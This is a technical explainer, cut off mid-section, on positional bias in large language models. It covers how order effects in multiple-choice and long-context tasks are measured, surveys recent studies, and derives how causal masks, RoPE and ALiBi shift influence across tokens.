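# Positional bias in large language models: measuring it, locating it inside the network and removing it

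## How language models use token order, and what positional bias is

A language model shows positional bias when its output depends on where a piece of content appears in the prompt, even though moving that content doesn't change the meaning. For example, "Between Microsoft and Nvidia, which is the better investment?" means the same as "Between Nvidia and Microsoft, which is the better investment?" A model that answers Microsoft to the first question and Nvidia to the second has picked whichever company was named first.

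In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) put questions of this form to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They used every ordered pair of 18 large American technology and media companies. For each company, they took the probability that the model chose it when the prompt named it first, and subtracted the probability when the prompt named it second. On the most general version of the question, the typical difference was 72.5 percentage points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 50.8 for the 7-billion model and 0.0 for the 14-billion model. The 14-billion model was still biased on other versions. It shifted 28.1 points towards the first-named company when the question concerned risk, and 48.8 points towards the second-named company when the question concerned growth and the instructions told the model to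 act as a conservative adviser.

### What happens between prompt and answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to every token's vector. At any point in the stack, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can examine how much each layer added, and most methods for locating a bias rely on this.

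Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then works on each token's vector separately. A head derives three shorter vectors from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of each token $j$ it may look at:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

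Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values $v_j$ with these weights, and the layer adds the result to token $i$'s residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token. In the investment question, the gap between the two companies' logits shows how strongly the model favors one over the other. Some of that gap is due to the companies themselves and remains in their favor or against them when their order is swapped. Positional bias is the part due to the slot, meaning the place an option occupies in the list.

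### How order gets in

The product $q_i^\top k_j$ has no term for the positions of the two tokens. Without the limit $l \le i$ in the sum or any other information about order, a head would average the same values with the same weights however the prompt was shuffled. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would lead to the same answer. Transformers therefore need a way to represent order, and they usually have two.

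The limit in the sum is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask the model could read that token instead of predicting it. In a comparison, the vector for the first company's name can't draw on the second name, but the second name's vector can draw on the first. Swapping the names therefore changes what each vector can contain, as well as how far each name is from the end of the prompt.

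Position encodings are the other source. The oldest kind adds a vector to each token's input to mark its absolute position. The model can learn these vectors in training or compute them from a fixed formula. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula, which uses sines and cosines of the position. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) instead subtracts a penalty $m(i-j)$ from the attention score, where $i-j$ is the distance back to the earlier token, so that distant tokens count for less. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and two earlier tokens, one step and five steps back, match a query equally well. Their scores then differ by 2 because of distance alone, and if the head attends to nothing else, the nearer token gets 88% of the weight and the farther one 12%.

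RoPE (rotary position embedding), which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe as a core component of modern transformers, works by rotation. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If $R_i$ stands for the rotation at position $i$, the product in the score becomes

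$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

The two absolute positions affect the dot product of the rotated query and key only through the distance between them. For a single pair of coordinates in which the query and key start as the same unit vector, the product is the cosine of an angle equal to the distance times the rotation speed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the mask and the position encoding are the only operations in a transformer that depend on token order. The MLPs, the normalisation steps and the projections that produce queries, keys and values all treat a given vector the same way at every position. But once attention has written positional information into the residual stream, a trained MLP can detect and use it, so a bias may well run through components that are not designed to depend on order.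 Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask creates a bias towards the start of the prompt, while distance-based encodings create one towards nearby tokens.

### The order of answer options

Researchers call it primacy when a model favours what comes early and recency when it favours what comes late. They use both terms in two settings, and the model does something different in each.

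Positional bias can arise in one setting when a model chooses from a list, as when it takes a multiple-choice test or judges which of two texts is better. Khan, L and Misri (2026) give a small example in *Bits or permutations?*. They asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and rotated the four options so that each appeared once in every slot. The right answer was flashlights and extra batteries. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, chose it all four times at its ordinary 16-bit precision. A copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits chose slot A all four times, so it recommended hats and sunscreen in one order and insect spray in another.

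They picked this item by a rule that searches for such cases, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is. The letters also stayed in place while the options moved, so the copy may have favoured the first place in the list or may have had a label prior, a preference for the letter A itself.

The same model can show a primacy bias in one test and a recency bias in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of text summaries, it more often favored the second. Swapping the candidates changed its verdict in 329 comparisons, and in these it chose the second-placed candidate in both orders 273 times and the first-placed one 27 times. Claude-Haiku-4.5 favored the second position even more strongly, choosing it in both orders 794 times and the first position only once. The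 tasks differed and 29 questions is a small sample, but the contrast is reason to be wary of claims like "GPT-4o-mini has a primacy bias".

The direction of the bias can change even within one project. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a replication of political science studies, a model compared pairs of statements in both orders. Its flip rate, the share of pairs for which the swap changed the winner, was 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second statement in the first study but had almost no net lean in the other. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias in judging is strongest when the candidates differ little in quality, as one would expect if position has a modest effect that a clear difference in quality can outweigh.

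### The place of evidence in a long context

In the other setting, the model has to find information in a text. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI assistant to retrieve a phrase from a 30-page affidavit. The assistant is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages. The bias here is a difference in accuracy that depends on where the evidence is, since there is no list of options to choose from.

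Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages per question. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% with no passages at all, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle. Accuracy plotted against position forms a U, similar to the curve psychologists find when people recall a list, which they call the serial-position effect.

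Even in 2023, not every model showed the U-shaped pattern. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the relevant passage appeared, and the smallest Llama-2 model favoured only the end of the input, while the larger ones favoured both ends. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured input length as a share of the context window, the most text a model can accept. When the input filled up to about half the window, models used information at both ends better than information in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage of the start faded and the advantage of the end remained. This is consistent with *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, in which models often did better with information in the middle than at the start. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026),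 where each query identified one exact fact about a drug, Claude showed no dip in the middle with inputs filling up to 97.5% of its window.

Newer models probably still do worse when the relevant text is in the middle of a long context, though the best recent evidence is hard to interpret. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of long filler text and tested nine models. When the filler consisted of other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newer models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) were within 6 points as accurate in the middle as at the end at 64,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of unanswered problems, all four newer models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Each condition had only 50 problems, so a single score is uncertain by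 up to 14 points either way.

A larger concern is that the prompt is full of unanswered questions, so a model may answer the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues concede that interference from the filler might describe the result just as well as position does. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. They could evidently solve the problem, but the extra copy also marks it as the one to solve.

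### Position information is not the bias

A language model needs token order to tell who bit whom and to match the letter A with the flashlights. Position information is anything in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) that could be used to recover a token's position. A working model should contain a lot of it. Positional bias, as defined at the outset, is narrower. It is a change in output when a reordering doesn't change the meaning.

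That condition takes some judgement to apply. A list of options can't be freely reordered if one of them is "all of the above". Search results are a subtler case because search engines put the most relevant page first, so favouring early passages might be sensible. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve was still U-shaped, so an assumption about ranking explains little of it.

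The aim is to remove positional bias while keeping the information that token order carries. Wang and colleagues' method makes the output independent of the order of the documents but preserves the order of words within each document. They warn that removing word order too could turn the model into a bag-of-words model, which registers which words occur but not how they are arranged.

Finding a token's position in a layer's activations is not evidence of bias unless that information is also shown to change the answer. A bias score can also improve because the model is too damaged to read its prompt. Such a model may answer at random, and random answers favour no slot.

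The first step is to measure the bias by giving the model the same content in different orders and recording how its answers change. Task scores cannot show which layers are responsible, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) stresses, so the next step is to locate the layers, heads and channels that carry the effect. It makes sense to intervene on them only after they have been located. The intervention then needs testing on prompts that were not used to choose it, including tasks that depend on order, which the model should still be able to do.

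The last step is to repeat the measurement at the numerical precision the model will run at. Many people store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory (quantisation), and a result obtained at 16 bits may not hold at lower precision. For Qwen3-0.6B, Khan and colleagues found a flip rate across option orders of 0.42 at 16 bits, 0.40 at 6 bits and 0.64 at 4 bits.

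## Measuring positional bias in a model's answers

Anyone who measures positional bias has to choose which orders to use and how to turn the answers into a number. Both choices affect what the result can show.

### Choosing the orders

When a model chooses between two options, researchers measure positional bias by showing it the pair in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts and saw every pair in both orders. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 10.9% to 92.3%, and in the median run the order determined the choice for 40% of the pairs. A model that always picks the first text picks each text exactly half the time, so a strong positional bias can look like no preference between the texts.

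Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so researchers often use only the cyclic orders. For options P, Q, R and S, these are PQRS, SPQR, RSPQ and QRSP. Each option, including the correct one, appears once in every slot, so an answer key in which A is correct too often can't be mistaken for a bias in the model.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a science test. The question was "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose slot A in all four cyclic orders, whatever A contained. The test prints heat first, so the model would have been right in a single run using the printed order.

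Cyclic orders miss some changes because they mostly keep the options in the same sequence. Ok and colleagues ran eight models through all 24 orders on four benchmarks. On average, 47.2% of questions got more than one answer, compared with 37.7% when they used only the cyclic orders. The two sets of orders ranked the results almost identically, so the cyclic orders are good enough for comparing models but understate how often order changes the answer. Khan and colleagues use eight orders: the four cyclic shifts of the original list and the four of the reversed list.

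To measure positional bias in a long context, researchers move the document that contains the answer and record the model's accuracy at each position, as Liu and colleagues did. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents per question and put the one with the answer 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th in turn.

### From answers to numbers

Suppose a model answers P, P, Q and P for the four cyclic orders above. Four orders make six pairs, and the answers differ in the three pairs that include the Q. The flip rate is therefore 3/6, or 0.5.

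The same-slot share is the proportion of pairs of orders in which the model picks the same slot. Here the model picked the first, second, fourth and fourth slots, so only one of the six pairs matches and the share is 1/6. In a cyclic set, a slot never holds the same option twice, so every same-slot pair is a flip. A flip can also happen when the model changes both slot and option. If the same-slot share is close to the flip rate, the model is mostly picking the same slot, and if it is much lower, the model's choices are changing in less regular ways.

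Slot skew uses all the answers to a benchmark together. If $f_r$ is the share of answers that fall in slot $r$ and there are $K$ slots, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\left|f_r - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

If the slot shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the skew is half the sum of 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which is 0.15, so 15% of the answers would have to move to another slot to make the shares equal. A model that always picks the first slot has a skew of 0.75, the highest possible with four options. Its flip rate is 1, because each order puts a different option in that slot.

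| Behaviour over four cyclic orders | Flip rate | Same-slot share | Slot skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, P, Q, P on a single question | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| A random guess each time | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 0 over many questions |
| Always the first slot | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A high flip rate alone doesn't show that a model favours any slot, because random guessing has no skew but a higher flip rate than many biased models.

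Papers also define the flip rate differently. Ok and colleagues count questions instead of pairs, and they count a question as flipped if its answer changes anywhere in the set of orders. The P, P, Q, P question would count as one flip out of one. The two rates can differ greatly. For Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits, Khan and colleagues found a pairwise flip rate of 0.42, but 77% of the questions changed answer under at least one of the eight orders.

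When there is an answer key, researchers can place the correct option in slot A for every question, then in slot B, and so on. The accuracy range is the highest resulting accuracy minus the lowest. It is easy to interpret, because a range of 12 points means that the answers to at least 12% of questions changed between right and wrong from one slot to another. But it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

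Another measure, for two options, is the change in an option's probability when it moves from second place to first. This can reveal a bias too weak to change the model's choice. However, the average can hide large shifts, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. The two political science replications in *JEV versus LLMs* had nearly equal flip rates, but the average shift was 3.6 points towards the second statement in one and 0.3 points towards the first in the other.

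Positional bias also has little effect on a probability that is already near 0 or 1, so some researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), which tests Google's Gemma 4, reports half of the change in log-odds caused by a swap. Across ten versions of the prompt, this value ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in favour of the earlier item. If the model had no other reason to prefer either item, it would choose the earlier one about 54% of the time at 0.17 and 71% at 0.88. The test had only 13 items, but the range shows how much the bias depends on the wording around the options.

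### Separating how often answers change from where they go

Many papers summarise the bias in a single score based on how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the slots. Ok and colleagues prove that such a score is the product of two quantities. They assume only that the set of orders is balanced, meaning that every option appears in every slot equally often.

Take a question on which the model always chooses the same content. Over the cyclic orders, that content passes through every slot once, so the question adds one answer to each slot and can't make the totals uneven. Any unevenness must come from questions that flip. Let $F$ be the share of questions that flip, $g$ the distribution of slots chosen on those questions, $f$ the distribution over all questions and $u$ the uniform distribution. Then

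$$f = (1-F)\,u + F\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad f - u = F\,(g-u)$$

The skew over all questions is therefore $F$ times the skew over the flipping questions. Ok and colleagues state this for the standard deviation of the slot shares and show that it also holds for total variation, which the skew formula above uses.

Very different models can therefore get the same score. The 40/20/20/20 split could come from a model that gives a steady answer to 80% of questions and always picks slot A on the other 20%, which makes the product 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15. It could also come from a model that flips on 60% of questions and, on those, picks A half the time and spreads the rest evenly across the other slots. The product is then 0.6 × 0.25, also 0.15.

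The equation doesn't hold if the orders aren't balanced, because even an answer the model picks every time can appear in some slots more often than others. With four orders drawn at random, the score typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

To find out what the two factors reflect, Ok and colleagues tested 41 openly available checkpoints (released versions of models) from seven families on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because every flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ orders, so at accuracy $A$ at most a fraction $K(1-A)$ of the questions can flip. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or lower and this limit has no effect.

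Flips were most common when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities in the original order. A randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap between these probabilities than a randomly chosen steady one about 85% of the time. The gap also helped predict flips among questions the model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just measure accuracy.

The skew among flipping questions correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.33). It followed the model's label prior, which is how much the model favours each letter. Ok and colleagues estimated this prior on 5% of the questions and found that the flipping answers in the rest leaned towards the same letters. Dividing the letter probabilities by the prior cut the skew by roughly a third but the flip rate by only about 2%. When they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters, the skew increased. This is good evidence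 that a preference among letters largely determines which letter a model picks when it is undecided, but it doesn't show why the model is undecided.

A study that reports only one of the factors can miss most of the bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which one of three options is "unknown". The model chose the three slots 31.8%, 34.1% and 34.2% of the time, a skew of less than 0.02. Yet on 7.8% of the items, it switched between answering and abstaining only because the options had moved.

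Conversely, a fall in a combined score does not always mean greater stability. When Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further, the combined score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of cases. That fell to 16% when they counted only changes too large to be sampling noise. Terminology adds to the confusion, because *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) uses "positional bias" for the skew alone and notes that a model can have none of it and still be sensitive to order.

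### Label prior or slot preference

The letters stay in place when researchers reorder the options, so an ordinary test can't distinguish a label prior from a slot preference. Everything in the previous section therefore applies to both. To separate them, researchers have to move the labels independently of the slots or remove the labels.

One way to tell a preference for a label from a preference for a slot is to reverse the labels, so that the list runs D, C, B, A from top to bottom. A model that favours the label A will now tend to choose the last option, while one that favours the first slot will tend to answer D. Reversal can't distinguish a preference for both A and D from a preference for both ends of the list, because A and D are at the ends in either order. Rotating the labels through every slot solves this but takes more runs.

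Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, used reversed labels in a study of much longer lists. They asked models to choose the correct candidate from a list of 5 to 160, numbered in order. The tasks included finding the right passage for a question (HotpotQA) and the right diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC). The correct answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but with 160 candidates on the diagnosis task, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%.

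A preference for small numbers or for early places could explain this result equally well. When Lin and colleagues gave the largest numbers to the earliest candidates, the models still favoured the start of the list, on these two tasks and on a third that used scientific papers. This is strong evidence that the models prefer early places in this setting, though they may also have a weaker preference for certain labels.

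The bias grew with the number of candidates, and accuracy fell. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 160 lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Prompt length was not the main cause. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a short list never lowered accuracy by more than 8.5 points, and on HotpotQA it mostly made no difference or helped slightly.

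Lin and colleagues also recorded which wrong candidate the model chose when the correct one was missing, then inserted the correct one at different positions while keeping the wrong ones fixed. The later the correct candidate appeared, the more often the model still made its original wrong choice. At least in long lists, a candidate that the model favours early seems hard to replace with a later one.

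With short lists, researchers disagree about whether a model's preference for certain labels or for certain positions matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls the question contested and cites a 2024 experiment in which the label had more influence than the position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, found that its models' bias depended mainly on position and secondarily on the label. The balance probably varies between models and tasks, so a study of position preference needs its own control for labels.

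Another method is to remove the differences between labels. *ABCD* (2026) puts the same kind of uninformative marker in front of every option, asks the model to write out its whole answer, and matches that text to the nearest option. It also uses nonsense questions with no real answer, so any consistent pattern in the responses must come from something other than knowledge. On these questions, some models followed the answer's position, some followed its label, and some followed the pattern of correct answers in the examples at the top of the prompt.

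The legal study tests whether a model uses the content of the answers at all by putting the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn and adding up the four accuracies. A model that ignores content is right only when the correct answer is in the slot it was going to choose, so its accuracies must add up to 1, whether it always picks A (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) or guesses at random (0.25 four times). A total well above 1 means that the content influences the choice, even if the bias is strong.

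### Logits, generated text and chance

Researchers with access to a model's logits can compare the scores of the letters A to D as the next token after the prompt. This takes one pass through the network, gives the same answer every time under a fixed setup, and shows how close the options were. But it forces a choice among the four letters, even if the model would have written something else. In Khan and colleagues' tests at 16 bits, the four letters together had only 79% of the next-token probability for Qwen3-0.6B and 73% for Qwen3-1.7B.

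Generated text is closer than logits to what users see, and it is the only choice when a model reasons before answering or when its provider doesn't release logits. But it requires a rule for extracting the answer. If that rule fails more often in some orders than in others, it can create its own bias, so studies should report how many answers they discarded.

A bigger problem is that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues put 535 questions to three closed models in the four cyclic orders, then asked the first order again. For gpt-6.1-sol, repeating the prompt changed 1.7% of answers and reordering it changed 1.6%. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for gpt-5.6-terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for gpt-6-luna. Only gpt-6-luna's difference was too large to put down to chance. That model's flip rate by questions was 34.2%, which would look like severe positional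 bias without the repeat for comparison.

*JEV versus LLMs* includes the same control, and there it supports the result. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, well below the flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%.

The eight answers to a question are also not independent, which affects the confidence intervals. Khan and colleagues have 9,600 answers per model but only 1,200 questions. If every question got the same result in all eight orders, treating the answers as independent would make the interval almost three times too narrow. They therefore draw questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's eight answers together, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

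The unit to draw should be the largest group whose members resemble one another. The Korean study draws whole templates because many of its items are the same sentence with different details. Ok and colleagues draw whole checkpoints for claims about models in general. Comparisons between two versions of a model should use the same draws for both, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out.

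### When a high score hides the bias

An easy test can reveal little positional bias. By the limit given earlier, a model with 95% accuracy over four cyclic orders can flip on at most 20% of questions, and one with 99% on at most 4%. The model may still favour a slot, but on an easy question it favours the correct answer too strongly for the slot to change its choice.

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested when positional bias can be detected. The study used 24,000 calls to run every order of the options on five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A chi-squared test, which checks whether differences between answer positions are larger than chance would produce, detected bias only where the model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that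 range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that a null result for them means the bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

The upper limit makes sense for any measure based on answers. The lower one may have more to do with this test, since Ok and colleagues found the most flips in the least accurate models. With only four models and five subjects, the exact boundaries are uncertain. It therefore helps to choose questions that are hard for the model, or to look at probabilities as well as choices.

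### How severe the bias is now

Li and colleagues published the broadest recent measurements in October 2026. They tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, on about 14,000 MMLU questions, placing the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn. The models answered directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy range in percentage points for the non-thinking versions of the models.

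| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

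The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the worst, with an average range of 20.7 points, but above 8 billion parameters the range shows no steady trend. Qwen3-235B has a wider range than Qwen3-8B when it answers directly, and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider range than DeepSeek-V3.2.

Step-by-step answers have a more consistent effect than worked examples. Without examples, they narrowed the range for six of the eight models, often by more than half. The range stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and widened slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. When models answered directly, worked examples helped some of them, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Some letters may be the correct answer more often than others in the examples, and a small model may copy that pattern.

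A model with little positional bias in English can have much more in another language. When answering step by step, GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a range of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model to stay below 4 points in all five languages.

Moving the key document through a context of 20 documents had less effect. In English, the gap between the best and worst of the five positions was 2.1 to 3.5 points for every model except Qwen3-1.7B, which had a gap of 6.8. Most models still did slightly better with the document at either end. In the 2023 test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a gap of 22 points. The newer test had 500 questions per position and no confidence intervals, and chance alone produces some gap between the best and worst of five results, so gaps of two or three points may mean very little.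 Its other documents were also chosen at random from the same dataset, which makes them easier to dismiss than the unanswered problems in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Thinking modes, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, looked best. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across slots and documents with thinking switched on. DeepSeek-V4 was already fairly even on the multiple-choice questions, and it was less accurate on them in thinking mode. Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had overlooked the most relevant document in another 28%.

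The claim that thinking models are nearly immune to positional bias is too strong for a result based on two models from one developer, especially when one of the tests is MMLU, where high accuracy can hide a bias. The bias still appears in harder judgements. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research proposal from a copy with a planted flaw, and they often succeeded in one order but not the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. In 92% of the cases that it got right in only one order, its explanation for the right answer correctly identified the flaw, so few of these were lucky guesses. Putting the original second also made models think for longer.

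In tests by Lin and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, but the model still favoured early candidates and still got worse as the list grew. Averaging over several orderings of the candidates helped more, adding about 20 points with 160 candidates.

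## Where position information comes from in a transformer

The causal mask and the position encoding have fairly simple effects within a single layer, but those effects compound across a model's dozens of layers. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from earlier positions, so a head that attends to one token also gets information from others indirectly. Knowing how the effects compound helps an investigator decide which tokens and layers to check first.

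### Tracing influence through the layers

Attention rollout is a way of keeping track of these indirect contributions. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $t$, with row $i$ holding the weights that token $i$ gives to every token it can see. If the layers did nothing but average, the share of token $i$'s final vector that came from input token $j$ would be entry $(i,j)$ of the product

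$$P = A^{(T)} A^{(T-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

for a model with $T$ layers. The last row matters most, because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

Take a prompt of three tokens in which each token attends evenly to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is one third of each token. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the first position still holds only token 1, while the second holds half of token 1 and half of token 2. Token 1's share is therefore

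$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.611$$

Token 2 gets 0.278 and token 3 gets 0.111. The first token gets the most weight, even though no head attends to it more than to the other tokens, because it can reach the last position by three routes (directly, or through the first-layer vector of token 2 or token 3), while token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one.

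This is a toy calculation. Real heads don't attend evenly, and it leaves out the position encoding, the MLPs and the residual path.

### Early tokens against recent ones

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their model is a stack of attention layers with one head each and no residual path or MLPs. They assume that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size and that the value matrices, multiplied together across layers, don't grow without limit. The attention scores are then bounded too, and since a softmax never outputs exactly zero, every permitted attention weight stays above some small number $\varepsilon$. With the causal mask and no position encoding, the influence of token $j$ on any token $i$ after $T$ layers satisfies

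$$P_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^{T-1} \quad \text{for } j > 1$$

where $C$ is a constant below 1. The reason is that each layer hands at least a fraction $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the influence held by token $j$ and its successors to the tokens before $j$, and the mask stops any of it from coming back. As the number of layers grows, all the influence ends up on the first token, whatever the prompt says.

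The theorem describes a limit and only weakly constrains models of realistic depth. Because $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than one divided by the prompt length, the bound for the second token in a 1,000-token prompt shrinks by less than 0.1% per layer.

Under a sliding-window mask, which lets each token see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, influence still collapses onto the first token, but Wu and colleagues' bound shrinks more slowly. Under a prefix mask, the first few tokens form a prefix that every token can see in full, even tokens inside the prefix, and the prefix tokens share the influence.

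Distance penalties pull the other way. With ALiBi's penalty of $m$ per token, the influence of a token $x$ steps back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{T-1+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first term counts the routes from that token to the current one, and the second is the penalty for the distance. The expression peaks near $x = (T-1)/(e^m-1)$. When $m$ is 0.5, each extra layer moves the peak about 1.5 tokens further back, so in a 32-layer model it would be about 48 tokens before the current one. A larger penalty moves the peak closer to the current token. The constant factors could move the true peak, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

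Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for RoPE under stricter conditions. The main version assumes that the model uses only the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates, that each query points in nearly the same direction as each key before rotation, and that the pair rotates less than half a turn over the whole prompt. That pair typically rotates by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the bias towards recent tokens is much weaker than ALiBi's.

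They also trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. The match was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data had no positional bias. The networks still did better when the match came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias. ALiBi's penalty reduced it considerably, and RoPE reduced it less.

None of this yet explains the U-shaped curve. The expression for ALiBi rises to one peak and then falls, and the networks trained on evenly spread matches didn't produce a U either.

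### Adding the residual path

Suppose the three-token example also has a residual path, so that each layer keeps half of every token's vector and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the first, middle and last tokens have influences of 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 on the last token. The last token now has the most influence because much of its vector has gone through both layers without mixing. The first still has more influence than the middle because it has more routes to the last token.

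| Rule in the toy calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, two layers | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Half residual, two layers | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| Attention only, four layers | 0.887 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Half residual, four layers | 0.565 | 0.238 | 0.198 |

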